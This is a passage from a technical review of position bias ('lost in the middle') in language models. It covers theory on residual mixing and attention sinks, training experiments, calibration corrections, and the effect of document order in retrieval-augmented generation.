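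In a network with infinitely many layers, later tokens keep some influence if the sum of λ over all layers is finite. If the sum grows without limit, all influence collapses onto the first token, as in the attention-only case. A constant λ leads to collapse even if it is only 0.01, because the sum still grows without limit. If λ instead shrinks from layer to layer as 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the sum stays below 1.65 and there is no collapse.

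No real model has infinitely many layers, and Herasimchyk and colleagues do not claim that the λ values they measured would have a finite sum if the network continued. The condition is still useful because it shows what to look at in a finite model, which is the total amount of mixing. These are the four-token influences for different depths and values of λ, with even attention:

| Layers | λ in each layer | Sum of λ | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
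|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.521 | 0.271 | 0.146 | 0.063 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.255 | 0.193 | 0.161 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 5 | 0.874 | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 1/10 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.162 | 0.129 | 0.459 |

With λ = 1/2, going from two layers to ten turns a U-shaped profile into an almost complete collapse. Ten layers with λ = 1/10 give nearly the same profile as two layers with λ = 1/2, so a deep network can keep its recency effect if each layer changes the representations only a little.

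### The test on trained models

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared the theory with ten trained models, from 3 to 176 billion parameters, on three collections of text. This gave 30 model-dataset settings. For each layer, they estimated λ from the sizes of the representation before attention, the update that attention adds, and the result:

λ = (size of result + size of update − size before) ÷ (2 × size of result)

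For example, if the update is a tenth as large as the old representation and points in the same direction, λ is (11 + 1 − 10) ÷ 22, or about 0.09.

They then measured each token's influence by calculating how strongly the probability of the predicted next word responds to a tiny change in that token's input. They scored each predicted profile by the average distance, as a fraction of the context, that influence would have to move to match the measured one. The mean distance was 0.09 with the measured λ (about 23 tokens in their 256-token texts) and 0.62 for the attention-only theory (about 158 tokens). Fixing λ at 1/2 in every layer, an older convention, gave 0.60, hardly better than leaving out the residual connection.

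The result held under a second measure of influence, which blanks out one token at a time. The theory's mean distance from this measure was 0.10, and the two measures differed from each other by 0.06, so there was little room for a better fit.

On texts of 2,048 tokens, the new theory still had the smallest error for all ten models. But for some of the smaller ALiBi models, it barely beat the fixed λ of 1/2. For the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, the new theory's error was 0.14 and the fixed λ's was 0.15.

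In a more demanding test, Herasimchyk and colleagues made the attention updates 20 percent weaker or stronger in six models and predicted how the influence of the first and last 26 positions would change. They got the direction right in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The predicted sizes were much less accurate. For weakened attention in SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, they predicted a gain of 9.6 percentage points for the last positions but measured 0.9. One likely reason is that their calculation doesn't include how changing one layer affects what later layers attend to.

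The theory's success also depends partly on how λ is estimated. A simpler formula, which divides the size of the update by the combined sizes of the update and the old representation, raised the mean distance from 0.10 to 0.24 on one of the text collections, and from 0.12 to 0.48 for the largest Qwen2.5 model. Neither formula uses the measured influence, so this isn't curve fitting in the usual sense.

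### A U shape before training

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) objects that λ values from trained models can't show that the architecture alone causes the bias, because training may have shaped them. Chowdhury therefore studied untrained networks, whose weights are random. Their attention scores are close to zero, so each token spreads its attention almost evenly over the tokens it can see. This even attention, as in the four-token example, allows an exact formula for a context of any length.

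For a long context and H layers of attention alone, the influence at a point x, measured as a fraction of the way through, is

ρ(x) = (ln(1/x))^(H−1) ÷ (H − 1)!

where 1 is an even share. With two layers, the influence is 4.6 at a point 1 percent of the way in, 0.69 halfway through and 0.11 at 90 percent. With residual connections, the profile becomes a weighted mixture of such curves for 1 to H layers, plus a spike of size (1 − λ)^H on the very last token.

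Chowdhury compared the formula with an untrained Qwen2 model with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens of context. The predicted and measured influence profiles had a rank correlation of 0.99. Removing RoPE made almost no difference, because rotating random vectors produces vectors that are just as random. Untrained GPT-2 models, which use a different positional encoding, also had U-shaped profiles. These results are good evidence that a U-shaped profile needs neither training nor a positional encoding.

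Some of the paper's stronger claims don't follow. Chowdhury calls the middle of the context a "factorial dead zone", after the (H − 1)! in the formula. With 24 layers of attention alone, influence halfway through would be about 10⁻²⁶ of an even share. But with residual connections and λ = 1/2, his formula gives about 10⁻⁴, because much of the influence goes through attention only a few times. The measured difference was smaller still. The highest point of the model's profile was about 100 times the lowest before training and about 1,000 times the lowest after.

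The recency effect in the untrained network is also too narrow to explain the "lost in the middle" effect. Influence spikes only at the last token and keeps falling until then, as it does over tokens 1 to 3 in the four-token example. In a typical prompt, the last token belongs to the question or to a marker after it, so the spike doesn't increase the last document's influence. In the trained Qwen2 model, the peak had spread over the last 10 to 15 percent of the context, which could include a document. Random weights can therefore explain why the final token matters so much, but the final document's influence requires a further explanation, such as a positional encoding that favors nearby text or the effects of training.

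### Attention sinks

In many trained models, a few tokens receive far more attention than their meaning would justify. These *attention sinks* are usually at the very start of the context, and are often a special token that opens every input. A common explanation, summarized in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026), is that the model learns during training to put surplus attention on the first token. There is a surplus because each layer runs several attention calculations in parallel, called heads, and the weights in each head have to add up to 1 even when there is nothing useful to attend to.

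Wu and colleagues attribute attention sinks to the mask, and earlier observations fit this account. When each token could attend only to a limited window of preceding text, the sink appeared on the first token of the whole context, not on the first token of each window. When several opening tokens could attend to one another, all of them became sinks.

But the mask does not make sinks inevitable. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) suppressed sinks without making the model worse at predicting text. They identify the number of dimensions available to attention and the lengths of the training texts as the main causes of sinks. In *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026) traced the sink in GPT-2-style models to three interacting components, but models that lacked any one of the three still developed sinks.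 The mask makes the first token an obvious candidate because every other token can attend to it, and models seem able to learn to use it as a sink in several ways.

A sink is also poor evidence that a model relies on early documents, because the attention can go to a single opening token, while the first document contains hundreds. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes an experiment by Qiu and colleagues in which the first token received 46.7 percent of the attention. When they added a gate that lets each head reduce its own output, the share fell to 4.8 percent. On a long-context benchmark with 128,000 tokens, the model scored 58.8 with the gate and 31.7 without it. The first token can still matter in other ways, and removing a start token that a model has learned to rely on can make its output much worse.

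### From influence to accuracy

None of these theories predicts how often a model answers correctly. Influence profiles are averages over ordinary text, in which most tokens have little to do with the next word. But when a question is about one fact, a trained model can attend strongly to the passage that matches it. A fact in the middle may therefore have enough influence to determine the answer, even if it starts at a disadvantage.

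Influence and accuracy can differ widely, as they did for MPT-30B. Its influence profile had peaks at both ends in 2,048-token texts, and Herasimchyk and colleagues' predictions for it were among their most accurate. But in Liu and colleagues' tests, MPT-30B-Instruct, a version trained to follow instructions, had nearly flat accuracy with 20 documents. Its accuracy dipped in the middle only when it looked up random identifiers. The architecture was the same in both tasks, so it can't by itself determine whether the accuracy curve is flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy was also flat, but on an easier test.

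The Llama-2 results fit the theory somewhat better. More layers should strengthen primacy, and the 7-billion-parameter model, with 32 layers, showed only recency, while the 13-billion-parameter model, with 40, showed a U shape. This is weak evidence, because the models also differ in size and, in the theory, total mixing matters more than depth.

The calculations also leave out each layer's *feed-forward block*, which processes every token separately, and its *normalization* steps, which rescale the representations. Chowdhury omits them because neither moves information directly from one position to another. They can still strengthen or weaken the information already at a position, and so change what later layers attend to. Herasimchyk and colleagues cite a study of a simplified model in which normalization itself produced a recency effect.

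Rollout also simplifies by treating influence as shares that can only add up, whereas contributions in a real network can cancel. Huan and Yuan (2026) give an example in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, with one contribution through the residual connection and one through attention. The first is 1 at the start, ½ in the middle and 1 at the end, and the second is −1, ½ and −1. Each is largest in magnitude at the two ends, but their sum is 0, 1 and 0, so all the influence is in the middle. They also show that a residual connection does not create a recency effect if the output depends equally on every position. It only preserves an advantage that the last token already has. In a chatbot, the last token has this advantage because the model predicts the next word from it.

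Rahimi and colleagues also broke down their estimates for trained models by layer and found that recency grew steadily with depth, while primacy was strongest in the early layers and then faded. This seems at first to contradict Wu and colleagues' theorem that primacy grows with depth.

The two results mostly concern different things, however. Rollout traces influence back to the original input tokens, whereas Rahimi and colleagues measured the importance of each position's representation partway through the network. By the last layer, the final token's representation already contains information from earlier tokens, and the model makes its prediction from that representation alone, so nearly all the importance has to be at the end, wherever the information came from. The early layers are closer to the input, so they allow a fairer comparison. In those layers, the last fifth of the positions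 had about 30 to 40 percent of the importance, and in two of the four models the first fifth had more than 25 percent, which is consistent with a mild U shape.

The theory explains the effect of length less well. Veseli and colleagues found that the advantage of the start disappeared as the input filled the context window, even though the model stayed the same. Herasimchyk and colleagues tested inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, and their theory has no term for how full the window is. The attention weights and λ could change on longer inputs in a way that removes the advantage, but nobody has yet measured them near the limit of a large context window.

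## How training and attention corrections change the bias

A model's architecture gives some positions more influence than others even before training. Training can change this bias, and researchers can also intervene in a trained model. In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) trained small models from scratch on simple memory tasks. The same architecture showed primacy, recency or a full U shape, depending on the task.

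### Memory tasks that produce a U shape

The tasks come from psychology experiments, in which people who study a list of words tend to remember the first and last ones best. In *free recall*, the model reads 64 random nouns and has to repeat all of them in any order, so every position matters equally. In *running span*, it has to repeat only the last one to seven nouns. If each number is equally likely, a correct answer includes the last noun every time, the fourth from the end in four trials out of seven, and the seventh from the end in one out of seven. In the combined task, the model does both for the same list.

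Salvatore and colleagues trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100,000 lists. In free recall, the models recalled nearly every noun, so accuracy hardly depended on position. But they tended to begin their answers with the start of the list, a kind of primacy distinct from the difference in accuracy that a position sweep measures.

Training on running span made recall more accurate for items near the end of the list, as the training data would suggest. Training on the combined task gave the GPT-2 models a U-shaped accuracy curve. The Llama model still recalled nearly everything after combined training, but it now began its answers with items from either end of the list.

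In another task, closer to ordinary text prediction, the model read a list of symbols, then saw a short stretch of it again and had to fill in the symbols that came next. Accuracy was close to its maximum when training drew the stretches evenly from the whole list, and also when it drew them mostly from the end. When training mixed the two, accuracy formed a U shape across the list, pronounced in GPT-2 and slight in Llama. Each mixed trial still included one evenly drawn stretch, so the model got as much practice on the middle of the list as before. The extra training on the end seems to have lowered accuracy in the middle.

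The researchers trained two other kinds of model on free recall to test whether the causal mask matters. A recurrent network, which reads one item at a time, strongly favored the start. T5, an encoder-decoder model whose encoder reads in both directions, had a flat accuracy curve and was about equally likely to begin recall at any position. This agrees with Liu and colleagues' nearly flat result for Flan-UL2. But the two networks differ in more than reading direction, so the comparison does not isolate the mask's effect.

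Disrupting the layers with the strongest attention sinks barely changed running span, but it worsened free recall throughout the list, most of all at the first item. On the combined task, the GPT-2 models lost their U-shaped curve. Disrupting a whole layer removes more than its sink, which weakens this evidence. But in GPT-2 Small, disrupting attention at any position other than the first harmed recall only near that position, so the first token does seem to have a special role.

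### Built in or learned?

Chowdhury found a U-shaped influence profile in networks with random weights and argued that ordinary training leaves it in place. Salvatore and colleagues see the U shape as an adaptation to what the training data requires. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the first is about influence and the second is about recall, which is a different quantity.

The built-in account explains why a U shape exists before training, and why models with a causal mask favor the start even when the task treats all positions equally. It does not explain why one architecture produces different curves after training on different tasks. It also does not fully explain recency, since the untrained network favors only the last token, while the running span task produced an advantage for several recent items. Wu and colleagues' small attention-only networks also suggest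 that the account is incomplete, because they developed a full U shape only when the training data favored both ends.

Chowdhury suggests why training might preserve the built-in shape. Training sends corrections back through the network, and these weaken along the same paths as influence does. In his account, the effective learning rate at a position is therefore proportional to its influence, so the model learns most slowly at middle positions. He trained a new Qwen2 model for 100 steps and found that the dip in influence at the middle deepened relative to the peak at the last token.

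A hundred steps is very little training, though. The free-recall models learned to retrieve the middle of their lists almost perfectly once the task required it, even if they learned it more slowly. Their lists had only 64 items, so this is weak evidence that a model can learn to retrieve a fact 50,000 tokens into a document.

Another of Chowdhury's experiments shows that training adds its own position effects. He joined 300-token excerpts from different documents without separators. The influence profile was smooth in the untrained network but had sharp spikes at the boundaries in the trained one. A trained model may therefore favor the opening of each document as well as that of the whole context.

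The architecture probably gives the model a default position bias, and training determines how much of that bias remains in its answers. How far this explains the bias in large models is uncertain, because Salvatore and colleagues did not measure how often ordinary training text requires recall from each distance.

### Subtracting position from attention

Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues tried to remove the bias from already trained models in *Found in the Middle* (2024). They first examined the errors that Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, made on Liu and colleagues' Wikipedia questions. The model often based its answer on the first document, even after the researchers shuffled the documents. Documents at both ends also received more attention than those in the middle. But when the document containing the answer was in tenth place, it received more attention than other documents did in that place,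 so the model had partly picked it out.

Hsieh and colleagues therefore described attention as a sum:

attention to a document at position k = relevance of the document + bias of position k + noise

To measure the bias, they place the same dummy document at each position in turn. Its relevance stays the same, so any change in the attention it receives comes from its position. Subtraction then removes the bias:

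calibrated attention = attention to the document at k − attention to the dummy at k

The result equals the document's relevance minus a constant, apart from noise. Suppose the pool assistant reads three documents, with the timetable in the middle, and gives them 9, 6 and 8 units of attention. If the dummy receives 8, 3 and 7 units in the same positions, subtracting gives calibrated values of 1, 3 and 1. The timetable is therefore rated the most relevant, even though it received the least attention.

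Attention is only roughly the sum of a document's relevance and a position bias. If it were exactly that, the difference in attention between two documents would be the same at every position. Hsieh and colleagues compared these differences at pairs of positions and found a rank correlation of 0.76. The approximation was good enough to pick out relevant documents. With the gold document in the middle of 20, it ranked in the top three by raw attention in 21 percent of cases and by calibrated attention in 68 percent.

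To change the model's answers, they multiply the attention on every token of document k by

αₖ ÷ (original attention to document k)

and then rescale everything so that the total attention on the documents stays the same. The target share αₖ comes from a softmax of the calibrated values divided by a temperature of 0.00005. At that setting, an advantage of 0.00005 in calibrated attention multiplies a document's share by about 2.7. The researchers intervened only in the last 16 of the models' 32 layers, since changes to early layers could make the output unstable.

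These are the results on the Wikipedia questions with 20 documents, as accuracy in percent before and after calibration:

| Model | Gold 1st | Gold 10th | Gold 20th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 71.9 → 66.4 | 47.3 → 56.2 | 50.7 → 51.8 |
| Tulu-2-7B | 56.9 → 57.2 | 35.3 → 43.1 | 46.6 → 61.5 |

With a second set of questions about invented people included, the gain for sources in the middle of the context was between 5 and 15 points. Losses for sources at the start offset part of Vicuna's gain, so its average in the table rose by only 1.5 points, compared with 7.6 for Tulu.

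The method's main drawback is the extra computing time, because the model has to process the prompt again for each position of the dummy document, or about 20 extra times for 20 documents. The method also requires access to the model's attention weights, which users of a closed model don't have.

Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tried a way to estimate the bias with less computation. Most documents in a long prompt are irrelevant, so the attention they receive at each position measures the bias. They corrected the attention scores for this bias and used them to move promising documents to the end of the prompt. On one Llama-2 model, the correction made no difference on 600 questions. On another, which had a strong recency effect, accuracy rose from 47.2 to 55.8 percent, but sorting the documents five times without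 correction reached 70.7 percent. An automated research system did most of the work and chose the settings using the same questions it reports results on, so the true gain may be smaller.

### Scaling one channel

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for the bias in hidden states, the lists of several thousand numbers that represent tokens. A *channel* is one place in such a list.

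They first showed that the causal mask leaves a trace of position in these numbers. In a few early layers of Mistral-7B, they blocked attention from a key-value pair in the middle of a list to the pairs before it, as if it came first. In later, unaltered layers, attention to that pair rose almost to the level of the first pair. Moving the pair's position numbers to the end of the range raised attention to it much less.

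To find channels that carry position, Yu and colleagues averaged the hidden states over 2,000 random strings, so that differences in content largely canceled out. They looked for channels whose average value steadily rose or fell along the string and kept the ten smoothest. They then tried several multipliers on each and chose the channel and multiplier that worked best together on 100 key-value examples. The search took about ten minutes.

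The correction multiplies the chosen channel by a number below 1, often 0 or −1. It applies only in the middle layers, and only to the attention computed for the prompt's last token. Applying it more widely generally lowered accuracy.

The paper's "up to 15.2%" is a gain of 15.2 percentage points in average key-value accuracy. Gemma-7B (from 82.3 to 97.5 percent) and MPT-30B (from 50.7 to 65.9 percent) both reached it. On the Wikipedia questions, the largest average gain was 9.3 points. This smaller gain is better evidence that the method generalizes, because the researchers chose the channel using key-value examples.

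The correction can also reduce accuracy. Llama-2-13B's average key-value accuracy fell from 71.0 to 53.9 percent, and from 74.2 to 41.2 percent when the pair was at the start. On LongBench, a more varied collection of 16 long-context tasks, no model's average changed by more than 1.3 points. The correction also increased the time needed to run 500 key-value prompts from 22 to 32 minutes, and the Wikipedia questions from 14 to 15 minutes.

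### Changing the position numbers

RoPE, the positional encoding in the Llama and Qwen models, works from each token's position number, and nothing requires those numbers to be consecutive. Zehle and Aßenmacher (2026), in *Can Calibration of Positional Encodings Enhance Long Context Utilization?*, keep the text in order but insert gaps into the numbering:

new position = t + c(m)

Here t is the token's original position, m is the number of the document it belongs to, and c(m) is the total gap added up to that document. In the most successful version, called Moses, c is 0 for the first half of the documents and 10,000 for the second half. In a 16,000-token prompt, token 4,000 keeps its position and token 12,000 moves to position 22,000, so no document has a position near the middle of the range. The method requires no measurements of the model, and the researchers did not tune the size of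 the gap.

They tested it with 100 documents, about 16,000 tokens, and had another language model grade the answers:

| Model | Numbering | Gold first | Gold in the middle | Gold last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary | 27.5% | 33.4% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With gap | 50.1% | 50.9% | 52.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | Ordinary | 56.9% | 53.1% | 56.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | With gap | 54.4% | 51.9% | 55.1% |

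Llama improved greatly, and its curve became almost flat. Qwen got slightly worse at these three positions and very slightly better at the two others tested. Avoiding bad middle positions does not fully explain Llama's gains. RoPE depends only on the distance between tokens, and the gap leaves the distance between the last document and the question unchanged. Accuracy for that document still rose 7.5 points, so the improvement must involve how the model uses the first half of the prompt.

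The pattern reversed on questions that require two facts. With 8,000 tokens of distracting text, the gap raised Qwen's accuracy from 25.3 to 38.3 percent and lowered Llama's from 12.5 to 10.8 percent. Another numbering scheme, with larger gaps toward the middle, cut Llama's accuracy from 34.5 to 16.4 percent even when the prompt contained only the two relevant facts. The technique needs no training or repeated passes, but users would have to test it on their own model and task.

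In *Mitigating Position Bias in Transformers via Layer-Specific Positional Embedding Scaling* (2026), Lv, Wang and colleagues instead divide the position numbers, using a different divisor in each layer. If a layer's divisor is 1.5, it treats tokens that are 3,000 apart as if they were 2,000 apart. Ten possible divisors for each of 32 layers would give 10³² combinations, so they allow only divisors that follow a smooth curve from the first layer to the last. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best curves, then searches for one that works well on a few hundred examples with the fact at the start, middle or end.

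The search takes three to four hours on four H100 processors, after which the model runs at its normal speed. With ten documents, Vicuna-7B's average accuracy rose from 59.9 to 63.6 percent, and its accuracy when the relevant document was in the middle rose from 55.4 to 62.0 percent.

### Training on answers at every position

Another approach is to train the model further on examples whose answers appear at different positions throughout the context. An and colleagues' 2024 method FILM, as described by Yu and colleagues, builds training examples with the key information at various positions. Zehle and Aßenmacher describe similar work that shuffles positions in artificial training data. Further training doesn't require measuring the bias first, but it changes the model's weights, so it takes training data, computing power and access to the model.

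Salvatore and colleagues' experiments give some reason to expect training on evenly spread examples to work, since models that practiced evenly on the whole list were accurate throughout. But the U shape came back when training put extra demand on the end of the list, so the benefit could depend on what else the model is trained on. Chowdhury says training that targets the middle is an important experiment still to be done.

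Worked examples in the prompt can also change the bias. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, gave models multiple-choice questions and moved the correct answer from option A through to D. For the small Qwen3-1.7B, the difference between the best and worst positions was 15.3 points. Adding five worked examples raised it to 56.9. The correct options in such examples may be unevenly distributed, which could teach the model to prefer one letter.

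### Making document order irrelevant

Li and colleagues call a model *permutation invariant* if its average accuracy stays about the same however the documents are ordered. This is a fairly weak requirement, because a model could answer the first 50 of 100 questions correctly with one order and the other 50 with another, and its average would be 50 percent both times. A stricter standard would require every answer to stay the same.

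A model can be designed to meet the stricter standard. A transformer represents order through its causal mask and positional encoding. Document order has no effect if each document's tokens can attend only to that document and the instructions before the documents, all documents start at the same position number, and the question comes after the documents and can attend to all of them. Swapping two documents then leaves every document's representation unchanged, and the question's attention is a weighted sum over the same tokens, which does not depend on their order.

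The drawback is that the model cannot use one document while processing another. If one document names a company's founder and another gives that person's birthplace, the model can connect the two facts only when it reaches the question. The layout would also differ from the model's training text, which could lower its accuracy. *Order-Independence without Fine Tuning* (McIlroy-Young and colleagues, 2024) aims to remove the effect of order without further training, and a 2025 follow-up by Brown and McIlroy-Young adds fine-tuning.

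Users without access to a model's internals can get part of the benefit of these corrections by asking the same question with several document orders and taking the most common answer. Twenty documents have about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible orders, but rotating the list puts each document in every position once in 20 runs. This still takes about 20 times as much computation as a single answer.

### Do newer models still need correcting?

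The methods from 2024 have had little testing on newer models. Hsieh and colleagues tested attention calibration only on Vicuna-7B and Tulu-2-7B. Yu and colleagues tested more models, including Llama-2, Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5, but all are now old. Yu and colleagues doubted that their method would improve Qwen2.5 much on traditional tests, since it already had nearly perfect scores on some retrieval tasks.

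Lv and colleagues found that several earlier corrections to positional encoding helped Qwen2.5-7B little. They did not test attention calibration or hidden-state scaling on it. With 20 documents, the model's average accuracy was 63.0 percent without a correction and between 63.0 and 63.4 percent with one. The model had room to improve, since its uncorrected accuracy ranged from 58.6 to 69.4 percent depending on the position of the gold document.

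Li and colleagues' October 2026 study covers more recent models, using 20 documents and 500 questions per language. In English, the difference between a model's scores at its best and worst positions was 6.8 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, which is older than OpenAI's GPT-6 models. In Arabic, DeepSeek-V4's difference was 6.2 points. Most models still did somewhat better with the gold document at the start or end.

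The smallest of these differences, 2.1 points, may be noise. It amounts to about ten questions out of 500, and the best of five scores will usually be a little above the worst even if position has no effect. The task was also easier than Liu and colleagues' original, because the other documents were chosen at random rather than being the passages a search ranked as most relevant.

Position mattered even less when DeepSeek's models wrote out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without it. In 38 percent of these cases, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile conflicting documents, and in 28 percent it had not picked out the most relevant one. Reasoning may also help because when the model copies a fact from the middle of the context into its reasoning, the fact then appears near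 the end.

Asking the models to think step by step had a similar effect on the multiple-choice questions. It reduced the difference between positions from 8.1 to 1.5 points for DeepSeek-V4 and from 12.1 to 2.7 for the largest Qwen3 model, but left GPT-5.2's at 3.6. Like repeating the question with different document orders, this method works with closed models and doesn't require measuring the bias. But it makes answers slower and more expensive, and DeepSeek-V4 scored lower on the multiple-choice questions with its long reasoning switched on. Li and colleagues tested with 20 documents, so their results don't show whether reasoning evens out accuracy in contexts of hundreds of thousands of tokens.

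## Document order in retrieval-augmented generation

A typical position sweep has exactly one gold document. A real search engine may return three documents with the answer or none, and it often ranks a convincing but wrong document next to the right one. In *Do RAG Systems Really Suffer From Positional Bias?* (2025), Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues found that the order of five real search results made little difference to accuracy. Other studies suggest that order matters more when a system gives the model many documents. Position also matters during retrieval, because a search program can miss a document depending on where in the text the answer appears.

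### Wrong documents benefit from good positions too

To measure how misleading a passage is, Cuconasu and colleagues give a model only that passage and the question, and tell it to decline if the passage contains no answer. For a passage without the answer:

distracting effect = 1 − probability that the model declines

They call a passage a hard distractor if it scores above 0.8 and a weak one if it scores below 0.2. One of their questions asks when the United States last hosted the Olympics, and the expected answer is 2002, when Salt Lake City held the Winter Games. A passage about the Summer Games that mentions Atlanta in 1996 scores 0.98, while one about Chicago's Olympic bids scores 0.19.

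The researchers then ran a position sweep on 1,500 factual questions from three public collections. This is the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, in percent, with one relevant passage among five:

| Hard distractor | Relevant passage 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| In 3rd place | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| In 5th place | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

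Without a hard distractor, moving the relevant passage changed accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Adding a hard distractor lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 7.9 points, depending on the positions of the two passages.

The effect of hard distractors also followed a U-shaped curve. In a test that varied a hard distractor's position among ten passages, none of which contained the answer, the model's probability of answering anyway was 36 to 44 percent when the distractor was near the start or end, and 28 to 34 percent when it was in the middle. In the Olympics example, the relevant passage was second. The model answered 1996 when the Summer Games passage was fifth and 2002 when it was third.

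### Five orderings of real search results

For the realistic test, Cuconasu and colleagues let search programs choose the passages. One program, BM25, matches keywords, and another, BGE, compares numerical representations of the question and the passage. They ran each with and without a *reranker*, a slower model that reads the first 25 results alongside the question and re-sorts them.

They put the top five passages into the prompt in five different orders. "Ranked" keeps the search order, and "reversed" puts the best-ranked passage last, next to the question. "Best slots" gives the highest-ranked passages the positions where the model had been most accurate in the sweep. For Qwen, the top passage goes fifth and the second passage goes first. "Least distraction" gives them the positions where a hard distractor had done the least harm. The test used new questions, so the researchers had not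 fitted these orders to it. With BGE and the reranker, accuracy in percent was:

| Model | Ranked | Reversed | Random | Best slots | Least distraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.8 | 68.0 | 66.7 | 67.3 | 66.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.5 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 71.7 | 70.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.1 | 69.6 | 69.9 | 69.6 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.6 | 74.3 | 75.5 |

No document order differed significantly from a random one. The choice of search program mattered far more. Qwen's accuracy was about 51 percent with BM25 alone, whatever the order, and 68.5 to 71.7 percent with BGE and the reranker.

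I̶t would be too strong to conclude that order has no effect.

Reversed order beat ranked order by 0.1 to 2.8 points for all four models, and also beat it for Qwen with each of the other three search set-ups. The significance tests compared each order with random order, not reversed order with ranked order. Because the comparisons share questions, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it is compatible with a small advantage for putting the best passage next to the question.

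The position effect was also small to begin with, since five passages leave few middle positions. Even in the controlled sweeps, position changed accuracy by no more than about 5 points, compared with 22 for GPT-3.5-Turbo in Liu and colleagues' test with 20 documents.

### How a distractor cancels the advantage

With the BGE retrievers, more than 60 percent of questions had at least one hard distractor among the top ten results. The setups that found more relevant passages also returned more harmful distractors. This is not very surprising, since retrievers select passages that seem to answer the question, and hard distractors fit that description.

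The sweep results give a rough idea of how the two effects cancel. Suppose a system always puts its top-ranked passage fifth and its second-ranked passage third, and that one of the two is relevant and the other is a hard distractor. Qwen scored 76.7 percent with the relevant passage fifth and the distractor third, and 71.6 percent with the two swapped. If the search program ranks the relevant passage higher with probability p, the expected accuracy is

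p × 76.7 + (1 − p) × 71.6

Ordering the passages by coin toss (p = 0.5) gives about 74.2 percent. A search program that gets the order right 60 percent of the time gives 74.7 percent, a gain of half a point, and one that gets it right 90 percent of the time gains 2 points. Putting the relevant passage in a good position therefore only helps if the system can tell it from the distractor, and a system that could do this reliably would do better to leave the distractor out.

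Document order matters less with real search results for two further reasons. Reordering the passages doesn't help if none of them contains the answer, and if several do, at least one is likely to be in a good position anyway.

### Evidence that settles nothing

Real documents also tend to be less decisive than the ones researchers write for experiments. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) used claims from seven fact-checking sites and searched the web for evidence with Google, Bing and a reranker. Human annotators judged 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. About half of the automatically retrieved evidence had no clear stance on the claim or was insufficient to settle it.

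Hagström and colleagues measured how far a piece of evidence shifts a model's answer, as a share of the largest possible shift. Suppose a model gives "true" a probability of 0.4, "false" 0.4 and "none" 0.2. After it reads evidence supporting "true", these become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The probability of "true" rose by 0.3 out of a possible 0.6, and the other two each fell by half, so the score is 0.5. A negative score means the model moved away from the answer the evidence supports.

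They compared their collection of real evidence with two artificial collections, using Llama 3.1 8B and the older Pythia 6.9B. With the artificial evidence, the models' answers shifted strongly toward passages that supported a claim and often shifted away from passages that refuted it. With the real evidence, the answers shifted less toward supporting passages and rarely away from refuting ones. The real evidence also contradicted the model's own answer less often. For Llama, supporting evidence did so in 58 percent of cases in the real collection, compared with 97 percent in one of the artificial ones.

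Hagström and colleagues found that no single property of the real evidence, such as its length or its similarity to the claim, was a good predictor of how much the models used it. They gave the models one passage at a time, so they did not test order. But their results are a reason to doubt that tests that move one clean, decisive gold document through the context measure what would happen with ordinary web pages.

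### How small question sets mislead

Studies of document order often disagree, partly by chance. Gabín, Pérez and Parapar (2026), in *Lost in the Evidence?*, tried to reproduce earlier findings with newer models and found that the choice of questions was a major source of variation. Small question sets could hide or exaggerate an order effect. The researchers drew repeated samples of different sizes to find how many questions a study needs for stable results, then used fixed sets of that size for the rest of their experiments.

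A calculation shows how large the problem can be. Suppose that changing the order of the documents changes whether the answer is correct on 10 percent of questions, some for the better and some for the worse. For a small difference between two orders on n questions, the 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(0.10 ÷ n)

With 50 questions, the margin of error is 8.8 percentage points, so a real advantage of 3 points could show up as a loss of 5 or a gain of 11. The margin falls to 2.8 points with 500 questions and 1.6 with 1,500. Cuconasu and colleagues used 1,500 questions, which was enough to rule out a large effect for their models, but they could have missed an effect of about one point.

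Gabín, Pérez and Parapar also re-examined a recent industry study and traced discrepancies to its limited range of questions and its use of language models as judges. Cuconasu and colleagues also used a model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to judge which passages were relevant and which answers were correct, although they report that Llama 3.3 70B did about as well.

When a search program supplied the documents, Gabín, Pérez and Parapar found that the effects of order and context size depended strongly on the model and on the quality of the search. Findings from idealized experiments did not always hold in this setting. On this evidence, a developer can't assume that the best order for someone else's system will work in their own.

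### More documents, more middle

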